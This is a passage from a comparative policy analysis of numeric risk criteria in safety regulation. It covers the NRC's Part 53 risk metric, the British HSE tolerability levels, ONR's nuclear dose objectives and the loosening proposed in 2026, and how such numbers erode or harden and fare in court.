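The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule. Many comments on the risk metric addressed whether it belonged in the regulation and whether the NRC should supply the number.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main trade association, wanted the metric in guidance. It argued that designs differ too much for a common requirement. Some companies with light-water reactors would keep using core damage frequency, while developers of very small reactors might prefer to show that even their worst credible accident would have limited consequences. NEI suggested that the regulation require only an "integrated safety assessment" that considers the remaining risk.

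The NRC agreed that the rule should accommodate all these approaches but did not approve any of them in advance. It refused to move the metric to guidance because that would remove "a foundational element of the regulatory framework" and make the process less certain for applicants. It also rejected NEI's wording, which would have tied this one section to the standard of adequate protection, because in the NRC's view no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

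These two positions are compatible because a requirement can be necessary without being sufficient. A driver, for example, must pass an eyesight test but needs more than good eyesight to get a licence. The argument about certainty is less convincing. If a regulation requires an objective but does not state it, applicants know that they need a number but not which number will pass.

Two members of the public asked for numeric criteria. Tom Gurdziel, who sent in more than two dozen submissions, wanted an actual number for acceptable risk. Joseph Hunt wanted the QHOs in the rule and argued that leaving them out put efficiency ahead of human health. In similar replies to both, the NRC said that the QHOs are one acceptable way to meet the requirement and that applicants may propose others that provide an appropriate level of safety. These replies address the concern that the goals would disappear,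 but they do not explain why an applicant should be free to choose a different level of risk.

UCS objected that the requirement was subjective and would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure this. UCS had the better argument on this point, because comparing new and existing reactors requires a common measure. If one applicant reports the risk of early death and another the dose from its worst accident, the NRC must convert the results before it can tell which plant is safer.

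The Breakthrough Institute had welcomed the removal of the QHOs in 2024, but it was also unhappy with what replaced them. It argued that the NRC had needed years of research and consultation to develop its own risk metrics, so a company could not be expected to invent one and get it approved within a single application. It also thought that letting each applicant define its own metric could subject similar companies to different standards, making the rule arbitrary. The institute wanted the NRC to offer predefined metrics and to treat a plant that met a comprehensive safety objective as safe enough. It cited the Clean Air Act of 1990 as evidence of how much radiation risk Congress considered acceptable.

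The NRC answered that applicants could use the QHOs or existing guidance and that it planned to publish more guidance on other metrics. It held that the Clean Air Act had not changed its powers under the Atomic Energy Act. It also distinguished adequate protection, the legal minimum for the plant as a whole, from an "appropriate level of safety", which is the test for the applicant's metric and only one part of the overall decision.

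The institute's position is less contradictory than it looks, because it opposed the QHOs as an addition to many existing tests and might have accepted a number that was sufficient on its own. But the NRC could hardly offer such a number without defining adequate protection, which it has avoided doing for decades and which the 1989 ruling does not require.

Some commenters feared that the QHOs would return as an unofficial requirement. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, called the metric a "back-door" attempt to restore them and wanted the NRC to delete the whole section. The NRC denied that mentioning the QHOs as an acceptable option would make them compulsory in practice. In *Part 53*, its analysis of the final rule, the Breakthrough Institute still expects most applicants to choose established benchmarks to reduce their regulatory risk. That seems likely,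 because an applicant that uses the QHOs has to show only that its plant meets them, while one that proposes a new objective also has to persuade the NRC that the objective is strict enough.

The NRC did make the final rule more flexible in two ways. Applicants may replace or supplement a full probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each possible accident would occur, with other systematic methods. This helps developers of new designs with little failure data, but it could make the resulting risk figures harder to compare. The NRC also dropped a proposed numeric threshold, under which a company would have needed approval for a plant change that reduced certain safety margins by 25%. It accepted that such a threshold was better set in guidance, although it had rejected the same argument about the risk metric.

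### Whether the goals eroded

The NRC has not raised either QHO figure since 1986, and in 2011 the commissioners reaffirmed that the existing goals were sufficient for new plants. The staff still use the surrogates to screen requirements and licence changes. Nobody has had much reason to challenge the numbers, because they cannot stop a plant from operating and they sometimes protect companies from further requirements.

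Opposition grew when the staff tried to turn the goals into binding criteria. Some objections were technical, and the commissioners could cite a long-standing policy against using the goals this way. But the episode fits the idea that a numeric criterion meets more opposition once it can block a project. The commissioners avoided the issue by requiring a measure of total risk without setting its value.

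Part 53 sets a stricter risk requirement than Parts 50 and 52, which do not require a comprehensive risk metric with an objective for the plant to meet. But its requirement is weaker than the one in the staff's draft, which would have held every applicant under Framework A to the same published figures.

Under the new arrangement, the NRC could also gradually weaken the goals without changing the 1986 statement. If it approved an objective of 1 in a million for early deaths at a new reactor, that objective would allow twice the risk that the QHO does, and later applicants could cite the approval as a precedent. The public would be less likely to notice such a decision in a single licensing case than in a rulemaking.

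## The British tolerability levels and nuclear safety targets

The American reactor safety goals remained guidance because the NRC's commissioners refused to put them into a regulation. In Britain, similar numbers came to work much like limits, though no one decided that they should. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published levels of tolerable risk as policy, nuclear inspectors turned them into targets, and companies designed their plants to meet the targets. In 2025 a government taskforce concluded that some of the targets were needlessly strict. In July 2026 the nuclear regulator proposed loosening four of the figures by at least a factor of five.

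### From a planning inquiry to a general framework

The levels go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE produced a first version in 1988 and revised it in 1992 as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to all industries.

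HSE divides risks into three regions, with these boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death.

| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE tolerates a risk between the two boundaries if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE chose 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most that any large group of workers should face over a working life. It set the upper level for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them.

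The 2001 document also says that HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The old Dutch orientation value for the same number of deaths was 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter. But HSE's figure marks the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, whereas Dutch municipalities used theirs as a reference point for ordinary planning decisions.

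### The law and the levels

None of these levels is legally binding. The legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable" and sets no numerical limit on risk.

An operator can meet the duty and still impose a risk above the tolerable level. Suppose a plant exposes a neighbour to a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, and the operator has taken every reasonably practicable measure. HSE would call the risk unacceptable and might try to stop the activity, but the operator would have a defence if HSE prosecuted it for breaching the duty.

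Now suppose another plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to an annual risk of death of only 1 in 2 million, but lacks a £500 alarm that would halve that risk. Over 40 years the alarm would prevent 0.01 deaths on average. The Treasury values each life saved at roughly £2 million, so the benefit would be worth about £20,000. The operator is probably breaking the law by not installing the alarm, although HSE would not normally take action.

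The duty doesn't explicitly count the wider benefits of an activity, such as clean electricity. In its 2001 document, HSE said that the government could properly consider such benefits but HSE itself should not. In the taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) used this distinction to argue that ministers should define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry.

### What the courts have said about the duty

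The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it was not reasonably practicable to shore up all its roadways. It lost in the Court of Appeal because it had produced no evidence comparing the cost of securing the roadway with the danger. The court did not put a figure on the cost or the danger.

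The European Commission later challenged the British duty. A European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, and the Commission argued that the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused employers too easily, because the directive allowed exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), in 2007. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short. The ruling left the British duty in place but did not endorse any of HSE's levels.

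In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing after years in a noisy knitting factory. The noise was below the maximum of 90 decibels over a working day that a 1972 government code recommended, but the Factories Act required her workplace to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, even though people already knew that lower levels of noise could damage some workers' hearing.

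Lord Mance, one of the majority, also criticised the test from *Edwards*. He called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a law that asks only whether the employer did all that was reasonably practicable, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. The taskforce also found that some of the older cases had asked only whether the cost was disproportionate, not whether it was grossly disproportionate.

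That word can greatly affect how much a nuclear operator has to spend. Fingleton reports that, in practice, an operator at the edge of the unacceptable region may refuse a safety measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the edge of the broadly acceptable region, the operator may refuse if the cost is more than the benefit. Suppose a filter costs £3 million and provides a safety benefit valued at £1 million. An operator near the upper boundary would have to fit it, but one near the lower boundary would not. If Lord Mance was right that ordinary disproportion is enough, neither would have to.

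### Whether a court has enforced a level

No reported judgment appears to have found an employer in breach merely because a risk exceeded one of HSE's tolerability levels. Prosecutors have little reason to rely on the levels, because the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, whether the risk was above or below them.

*Baker* comes closest to an exception, although the figure in that case came from a different document. The court in effect used a non-binding figure to judge whether the employers had acted reasonably. This protected the employers, as the NRC's safety goals sometimes protect reactor companies.

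HSE also went to court after Wolverhampton City Council went against its advice and approved student housing near a site that stored liquefied petroleum gas. HSE wanted the council to consider revoking the permission. In *Health and Safety Executive v Wolverhampton City Council* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the council could take into account the compensation it would have to pay the developer for revoking it. The court had no numeric risk limit to apply, whereas a Dutch court in the same position could have asked whether the homes stood inside the one-in-a-million contour.

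### Nine targets for nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), once a division of HSE, licenses Britain's nuclear sites. Operators have to justify the safety of each site in a safety case, which ONR's inspectors assess using the Safety Assessment Principles. These contain nine numerical targets, each with two values. The basic safety level corresponds to the edge of HSE's unacceptable region, and the basic safety objective to the edge of the broadly acceptable one.

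The table gives the main values before the 2026 revision. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and 1 mSv equals 100 millirem.

| Measure | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv (also a legal limit) | 1 mSv |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv (also a legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| Yearly risk that accidents kill a given person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
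| Yearly frequency of accidents that give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Yearly risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Two of the nine targets cover the risk of death from accidents, one for people on the site and one for people off it. Three more cover average doses to groups of employees, doses from faults that the plant's design must withstand, and accidents that expose people on the site.

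ONR's objective for accidents with 100 or more deaths is the same as the old Dutch orientation value for that number of deaths. However, ONR's is harder to meet because it counts eventual deaths from cancer, including those far from the site.

Two of the safety levels, the maximum doses for workers and for the public, are also legal limits under the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. Exceeding any of the other safety levels is not an offence in itself. The framework "has no legal status", according to the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

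Even so, a company cannot safely ignore the other safety levels. Nobody may build or operate a nuclear installation without an ONR licence, and ONR expects every new installation to meet all the levels. An old plant that exceeds a safety level may continue only if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably can. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down or restricting its operation.

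ONR meant the objectives only as screening levels, below which further examination of a safety case would waste its inspectors' time.

### The arithmetic behind 0.02 millisieverts

The objective for people living near a nuclear site comes from dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk, one in a million a year, by the risk of fatal cancer in the linear no-threshold model, 5% per sievert:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year

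This is a very small dose. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective. In Cornwall, where the rocks give off more radon gas, the average is 8.3 mSv, so moving there from an average part of the country raises a person's yearly dose by 280 times the objective.

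The taskforce took these comparisons as evidence that the objective was far too low. They show that 0.02 mSv is small compared with other doses, but not that larger doses are harmless. On the same linear model, the average background dose carries a risk of more than 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE does not accept a risk of 5 in a million from a chemical company without further questions just because the company's neighbours face bigger risks in traffic.

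A better criticism is that the objectives were inconsistent with one another. The taskforce wrote that ONR had derived its dose objectives from HSE's levels and the linear model, but that method gives only the objective for the public. An employee who works with radiation and receives a dose equal to the 1 mSv objective faces a risk of 50 in a million a year, fifty times the broadly acceptable level. For other employees on the site, the objective of 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million a year.

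Regulators also changed some of the objectives for reasons unrelated to risk. They lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR has acknowledged that the reductions "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates", which had hardly changed. The objectives were meant to identify risks too small to deserve an inspector's attention. Falling doses are good evidence of what companies can reasonably achieve, which is relevant to the legal duty, but they do not show which risks are that small. If the objective is lowered whenever the industry improves, a plant that once met it can later miss it without becoming any more dangerous.

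### How guidance came to work like a limit

Defenders of the objectives say they only mark the point at which inspectors can stop their scrutiny. Fingleton answers that companies and regulators have both treated them as targets and objectives, as their names suggest. ONR encouraged this by stating in its principles that the objectives reflect modern standards and expectations.

Companies also had practical reasons to comply. They usually expected that adding a safety measure would take much less effort than persuading the regulator it was unnecessary. Some newcomers to the British market worried that arguing would damage their reputation with ONR. Suppliers and design firms also made assumptions about what inspectors would want, often without asking. Companies with too few experts of their own relied on the published guidance because they couldn't defend a different approach.

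One of the taskforce's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, an established design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. During the assessment, the company added fine filters to the ventilation of two parts of the plant. According to the taskforce, the filters reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that refers to the limit for the public, they lowered a neighbour's risk by about 5 in a billion a year.

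Another dispute over the same reactor concerned how high a crane could lift spent fuel. Some inspectors wanted the company to follow the 30-centimetre limit used at Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative they discussed needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much additional time and expense. The 30-centimetre limit came from what British regulators call relevant good practice, meaning established ways of controlling a hazard, and was not one of the nine targets. The taskforce thought that relevant good practice, too, had become stricter over time, because the newest plant tended to set the standard for the next.

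The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, persuaded its regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building, saving about £94 million and nine months. The regulators could not have agreed to this if the guidance had been a legal limit.

The taskforce's account is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because the report does not name the companies or officials who supplied the evidence, a choice made to encourage openness. Its examples show individual decisions that cost a lot for little benefit, but not how much the dose objectives add to the high price of British nuclear power. In April 2026, a witness discussing the review with a UK parliamentary committee described a problem with the whole system and said that the reviewers had not simply blamed risk-averse regulators.

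### What the taskforce recommended

Three of the taskforce's 47 recommendations concern the levels and the duty. Recommendation 6 was that the government, rather than the regulators, should define tolerable nuclear risk. Ministers would also direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

This would give the lower level formal legal weight for the first time, turning it from a screening level into a presumptive value that favours the operator. The owner of the plant without the £500 alarm could point to its risk of 1 in 2 million, and ONR would need a strong reason to ask for further risk reduction. The taskforce considered going further and creating a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which the law would treat a risk as ALARP, but decided that a direction would be enough.

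Under recommendation 7, the regulators would review all their numerical targets and align them with the government's definition and international levels. The taskforce noted that international and British health bodies advise a maximum of 0.3 mSv a year for planning the public's exposure to a single source, and that operators in Canada and Japan typically use 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

That comparison exaggerates how far Britain differs. The international figures are dose constraints, which an operator should plan to stay below while still looking for reasonable reductions. The British objective was the level below which the regulator stopped looking for further reductions. A closer equivalent is the American proposal to let companies skip the cost analysis for public doses below 25 millirem, or 0.25 mSv. That is still more than twelve times the British objective, so the taskforce was right that Britain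 was strict, but the American figure comes from a proposal to relax the rules.

Recommendation 8 was to use secondary legislation to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of ordinary proportionality. A company would weigh the cost and difficulty of a measure against the nature of the hazard, its likelihood and the number of people it could harm. It could also consider whether the measure would prevent "a desirable activity", which would bring some of the wider benefits of nuclear power into the legal test. The 1974 act covers all employers, so a general change to its meaning would also affect chemical plants, railways and building sites.

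The nuclear industry broadly welcomed the report, according to Burges Salmon. Michael Freeman of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Out-Law News that the report's premise was "undoubtedly correct", because British nuclear regulation had built up over decades into a complex mix of laws and policies. Parliament has reason to clarify the present test, since much of the legal argument has been about what it means, but that uncertainty alone does not justify choosing the weaker test.

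Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex were much more critical. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the reforms rest on assumption and downplay safety risks, and that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The taskforce did not examine that comparison because it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. The comparison matters for recommendation 8 because the value of allowing a "desirable activity" depends on what would replace it.

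### The government's response

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but planned to carry out some of them differently, as Burges Salmon's *Building our nuclear nation* explains. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, calls the 0.02 mSv figure "overly conservative" and says it leads to upgrades with no health benefits.

The government first asked an independent expert panel whether issuing the direction to ONR would be appropriate. The panel would also compare ONR's methods with those of foreign nuclear regulators, other dangerous industries and hospitals, and consider whether HSE's framework was a suitable basis for numerical nuclear targets. Its deadline was June 2026.

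The government decided in advance that the panel could not revise the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's levels. HSE's broadly acceptable level and the linear model together always give 0.02 mSv, so the panel could recommend a higher figure only by breaking the link between the dose objective and that level. The claim that reductions below that level bring no health benefits contradicts the linear model, which the government kept. Under that model the benefits exist but are very small, which is a reason to weigh them against cost.

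The government's response is less clear than the taskforce was about what the duty means. In the main text, the government promises to define "gross disproportion" in legislation, which suggests keeping the test, but in the annex it promises to clarify the definition of proportionality with regard to the taskforce's suggestions, which would replace the test. The government planned to finish any changes by the end of 2026 and said that they would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. That promise is hard to reconcile with the taskforce's version, because an operator near the upper level who now has to spend up to ten times the benefit of a safety measure might be able to stop at a much lower multiple.

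The government also plans to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth in its decisions. ONR would then have some of the mixed responsibilities of the American FAA, which both promotes and regulates rocket launches. In the meantime, the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* encourages companies and regulators to take account of previous decisions and provide ways to get a second opinion.

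On 30 September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. A different panel, under Lord Vallance, oversees the whole programme and reports to the prime minister's office, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

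### The draft numbers of July 2026

ONR began revising its principles in September 2025, two months before the taskforce's final report (ONR, 2025). It published a draft on 27 July 2026 and opened it for comment until 18 September (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The consultation document (ONR, 2026) lists four new figures. The last column of the table applies the linear model to the two that cover normal operation.

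| Who receives the dose | Old objective | Draft level | Yearly risk of fatal cancer at the draft level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work directly with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 1 in 40,000 |
| Person off the site, normal operation | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 1 in 200,000 |
| Person on the site, after a fault the design must withstand | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | Depends on how often the fault occurs |
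| Person off the site, after such a fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv | Depends on how often the fault occurs |

The draft keeps HSE's levels for workers and the public and lists no change to the objectives for serious accidents. It merges the two targets for the individual risk of death from accidents, which leaves eight targets.

Suppose a nuclear site exposes a neighbour to a dose of 0.05 mSv a year, which carries a risk of 2.5 in a million. Under the old objective, an inspector would have asked whether the operator could reduce it. Under the draft, the inspector should not seek any improvement if the operator's estimate is credible. The same calculated risk at a chemical plant would still be above HSE's broadly acceptable level, and HSE would look more closely. The change would bring ONR closer to foreign nuclear regulators but further from HSE.

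It also makes the draft inconsistent. ONR defines the new levels as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region and uses HSE's figure of one in a million for that boundary, but its new public dose level carries five times that risk. The draft does not revise the linear model or offer a new estimate of the risk.

To justify the new public figure, ONR cited the doses that existing and modern sites can cause and how accurately those doses can be measured. The measurement point is reasonable, because an inspector can hardly verify an extra 0.02 mSv when natural background varies by several millisieverts from place to place. But companies also calculate doses from the amount of radioactive material they release, so the regulator may still be able to assess a dose too small to measure. Neither reason shows that the risk is smaller than HSE's level implies.

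Raising the figure without new evidence about the risk fits the definition of erosion. It also partly reverses a tightening of the dose targets that was also made without new evidence. The likely harm is small. If 10,000 people near a site each received 0.1 mSv a year instead of 0.02, the linear model would predict one extra cancer death every 25 years. The international body that recommends the model warns against adding up very small doses in this way, because their effects are so uncertain. The legal limit of 1 mSv a year would still apply.

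ONR also tried to address hardening by changing the wording. The draft renames the targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "regulatory focus levels". It says that neither are targets and that operators can choose their own measures of risk, which resembles the NRC's new rule for advanced reactors. The new names should reduce misunderstanding, but a company that wants an easy approval will still have a good reason to design to the regulator's number. If companies do that, the main effect will come from the looser numbers.

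Under the draft, ONR would no longer press for improvements below the new level, but the operator's legal duty would stay the same. This is weaker than the direction the taskforce wanted, which would normally require ONR to accept that the operator had already done enough.

Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief executive, told ministers in September 2026 that the regulator could be more agile while staying "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR planned to publish the final principles in December 2026 and to update the risk framework once it had the expert panel's findings. It left open a further revision after that.

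## How the regimes compare on erosion and litigation

The seven regimes contain ten criteria with histories long enough to compare. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Criterion | Legal force | Value at the start and now | Main erosion or hardening | Usual result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch individual risk near hazardous sites | Policy norm, then a legal limit for homes from 2004 | 1 in a million a year, unchanged | Hardened into law; disputes moved to distances and calculation rules | A breach makes a plan or permit unlawful |
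| Dutch societal risk | Guidance with a duty to give reasons, until 2024 | 0.001/N² a year; now no number | Government replaced it with mapped zones | Courts could review the municipality's reasons |
| Groningen earthquakes | Presumptive value | 1 in 100,000 a year, unchanged | Delays in strengthening houses | Court made the minister apply it, then upheld the figure |
| US rocket launches | Legal limit, with waivers | 30 in a million per launch for debris; now 100 in a million for all hazards | FAA raised the number and granted waivers | The FAA, not a court, dealt with the main breach |
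| US radiation doses | Legal limits, plus the ALARA duty | 5 rem a year for workers, 0.1 rem for the public, unchanged since 1991 | NRC proposed to drop ALARA and add ways to exceed the limits | The NRC, not a court, rejected the main challenge |
| US toxic air pollutants | Presumptive value | Lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, unchanged | Hardened when Congress endorsed it; presidential exemptions | Courts defer to EPA |
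| US food additives (Delaney clause) | Absolute ban | Zero; no longer covers pesticide residues | Congress narrowed the scope | Courts refuse exceptions for trivial risks |
| NRC safety goals | Guidance | 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, unchanged | Commissioners kept them out of a regulation | Opponents cannot enforce them |
| HSE levels for the public | Guidance | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, unchanged | Planning advice gave them extra weight | Courts apply the duty behind them |
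| ONR dose objective for the public | Guidance | 0.02 mSv a year; 0.1 mSv in the 2026 draft | Companies treated it as a target, then ONR proposed to loosen it | Companies settle disputes with ONR |

### Binding numbers and the disputes around them

Two of the three legal limits kept their value, as did both presumptive values and two of the four guidance values. With so few cases, this is no evidence that legal force protects a number from change, although it might be expected to do so by shifting the pressure to calculations and exemptions.

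The launch risk limit fits the claim worst. It binds companies directly, yet the FAA raised it through ordinary rulemaking. The NRC also writes its own dose limits, but it refused when petitioners asked it to raise them. One difference is that the FAA could cite the Air Force and NASA, which had already adopted the looser figure, while expert bodies on radiation recommended the existing limits or lower ones.

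Disputes did shift to the calculations. The Dutch LPG industry negotiated over safety distances, American chemical companies contested the potency of ethylene oxide, and SpaceX disputed the results of blast software. Calculation methods vary enough to leave plenty of room for such disputes. RIVM and INERIS's *Benchmark study for a flammable liquid depot* compares a Dutch and a French risk assessment and reports that the two countries calculate risk in significantly different ways, although both use the results for permits and land-use planning.

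However, numbers that are not legally binding can also lead to disputes over calculation. The Groningen norm was only ministerial policy, yet NAM, the mines regulator and the minister argued for years about the models behind it. Such disputes seem to arise whenever an expensive decision depends on a number.

Exemptions often go to existing operations, as they did under the Dutch decree, the FAA's licensing rules and ONR's safety levels. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021), in *Living with Legacy Risk*, attribute this to the large costs that removing an old hazard can impose on the people exposed to it. They conclude that the only solution for large structures such as dams is to negotiate until everyone affected agrees. That requires trust, which is often missing. During decades of talks about expanding Amsterdam's airport, residents repeatedly discovered that the authorities had already agreed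 to the expansion.

A government can also keep one risk limit unchanged and set a looser one for the next hazard. Dutch policymakers had justified their limit of a one-in-a-million chance of death a year partly by comparing it with the risk from floods. The sea defences built after the 1953 disaster were designed to limit the chance of a flood to 1 in 10,000 a year, and past floods had killed about 1% of the people exposed. Multiplying these figures gives a highest individual risk of about one in a million a year.

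Later studies found that the flood risk was much higher. In 2013 the government set the flood norm at 1 in 100,000, arguing that floods have natural causes and that reducing the risk further would cost too much. It later used the same figure for Groningen. The Meijdam committee had justified that choice by the principle of equal treatment, but Ale and colleagues attribute the gap between the Dutch norms to "available budgets". They say that meeting a norm of 1 in a million in Groningen would have meant demolishing the existing houses and building new ones. The limit for hazardous sites thus kept its value partly because the government did not extend it to hazards for which meeting it would have been very expensive.

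A stable limit is also weak evidence about the actual risk, which may rise until it reaches the limit. Ale and colleagues respond that speed limits reduce serious accidents overall, even though some drivers go as fast as the law allows when they should slow down.

Guidance can have the same drawback. *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003) describes British companies that cite HSE's upper level for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, as a reason not to improve. A company with 100 workers might point out that it has had no fatal accident in twenty years. But if its risk were exactly at that level, the expected number of deaths in that time would be 100 × 20 × 0.001 = 2, and there would still be about a one in seven chance of none. The company's record is therefore weak evidence that its risk is well below the level.

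### Guidance values in court

None of the rulings behind the table overturned a guidance value. One explanation, which is broadly right for the NRC's safety goals and HSE's levels, is that nobody can sue over a number without legal force. British litigants argue about the underlying duty instead. For example, Rimington and colleagues describe a failed challenge under human rights law to the rule that employers must prove they did everything reasonably practicable.

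The standard British courts apply is usually a way of working rather than a risk figure. An employer cannot use cost to justify ignoring accepted good practice, because such practice is reasonably practicable almost by definition. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE likewise expects operators of sites where major accidents could happen to follow at least "relevant good practice".

The Groningen norm fits this explanation worst. It appeared only in ministers' letters, but it helped residents and local authorities overturn two decisions on gas extraction, because the minister had neither applied it nor justified an alternative. The NRC was in a stronger position because its commissioners had said in 1990 that the goals were not for deciding individual licences. A number's usefulness in court therefore depends on what the authority has promised to do with it, as well as on its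 formal status.

The explanation also doesn't account for the survival of the binding and presumptive figures. The Dutch court accepted 1 in 100,000 for Groningen as a reasonable choice, and the D.C. Circuit left EPA to decide what cancer risk was acceptable. The courts rejected the risk thresholds that the FDA and EPA tried to read into the Delaney clause, but only because Congress had left no room for any threshold. Guidance values probably survived as much because judges were reluctant to choose risk figures as because the values lacked legal force.

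In Britain, public inquiries have served some of the functions that courts serve elsewhere. The Sizewell B inquiry prompted HSE to publish its risk levels. A later inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, recommended that the chance of an accident killing 100 people be below 1 in 100,000 a year, the same figure as ONR's safety level.

An inquiry can also change the outcome of a decision made under ALARP. In 1994 Railtrack, which ran Britain's railway network, argued against fitting automatic signalling across the whole network. It valued each death avoided at £2.8 million, well above the £1 million then used for road safety, and still found the cost too high. HSE did not accept the exact value but agreed that even a much higher one would not justify fitting the system everywhere. After two major accidents, a public inquiry recommended fitting it to all high-speed lines by set dates.

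### How guidance hardens into a limit

British nuclear regulation is the best example of guidance that became binding in practice through the habits of inspectors and companies, though the inspectors were also following instructions. Rimington and colleagues reproduce part of a checklist that HSE gave its nuclear inspectors. Inspectors were to expect the strictest standard of good practice if several applied, and to ask whether a company's study of its options began with the safest or the cheapest.

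Rimington and colleagues regard this process as a strength. Inspectors identify the best current practice and try to make it standard, and companies are not supposed to return to weaker practice. Radiation doses to workers show that this can work well. In 1987, when European governments last revised their common limit before the report, most thought it impracticable to go below 50 mSv a year. British operators had already reduced their highest doses well below that, so Britain adopted a maximum of 20 mSv in its own practice. By 2003 doses almost never exceeded 5 mSv. The 20 mSv maximum is now a legal limit in Britain.

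Hitachi-GE added filters to its reactor design through a similar process, but the remaining risk was already so small that their benefit was negligible. This kind of progressive tightening needs a stopping point, and ONR's objectives could not provide one while companies treated them as targets to beat.

Inspectors can be strict without a numeric criterion. In 1992 monitoring raised doubts about the strength of the pressure vessel at the Trawsfynydd nuclear power station in Wales. Nobody could inspect the vessel directly. Experts from outside HSE thought the safety margins were ample, but HSE's own experts insisted on operating conditions that would have made the station uneconomic, and it closed in 1993. A later physical examination supported the outside experts' view.

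The Dutch orientation value for societal risk is the weakest fit for the claim that guidance hardens into binding limits in practice. Municipalities used it for decades, and the LPG industry agreed to stop sales at stations that failed it, but the government later abolished it. The NRC's safety goals also remained guidance, although the staff used them routinely. One likely reason for the difference from British nuclear regulation is that a British nuclear company depends on a single regulator for its licence and has to deal with it for decades. A Dutch municipality approving a housing plan had no comparable reason to treat the orientation value as compulsory.

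The trend was mixed even in Britain. In 2005, according to Ale and colleagues, HSE removed the requirement for a "suitable and sufficient" numerical risk assessment from its safety case regulations. Companies instead had to show how they complied with the law as a whole.

### Whether absolute rules last until the legislature removes them

Almost all the evidence for this claim comes from the Delaney clause. Congress suspended the ban on saccharin in 1977, before any court had ruled on trivial risks. Courts later refused to let the FDA and EPA ignore such risks, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause.

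The Delaney Clause's ban on carcinogenic additives weakened in practice even though Congress had not changed it. Red No. 3 is the clearest example, because the FDA left the dye in food for 35 years after banning it in cosmetics. A court also let the FDA approve a green dye that contained a carcinogenic impurity, which narrowed the ban without any action by Congress. Judges enforced the clause when an agency openly claimed an exception for small risks, but the ban had much less effect when an agency delayed or found a narrower reading of the text.

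Agencies may also avoid creating absolute rules, as EPA did when it withdrew its proposed goal of zero vinyl chloride emissions. If agencies and legislatures adopt absolute bans mainly where they expect compliance to be cheap, existing bans will seem more durable than bans in general would be.

### Similar results under different law

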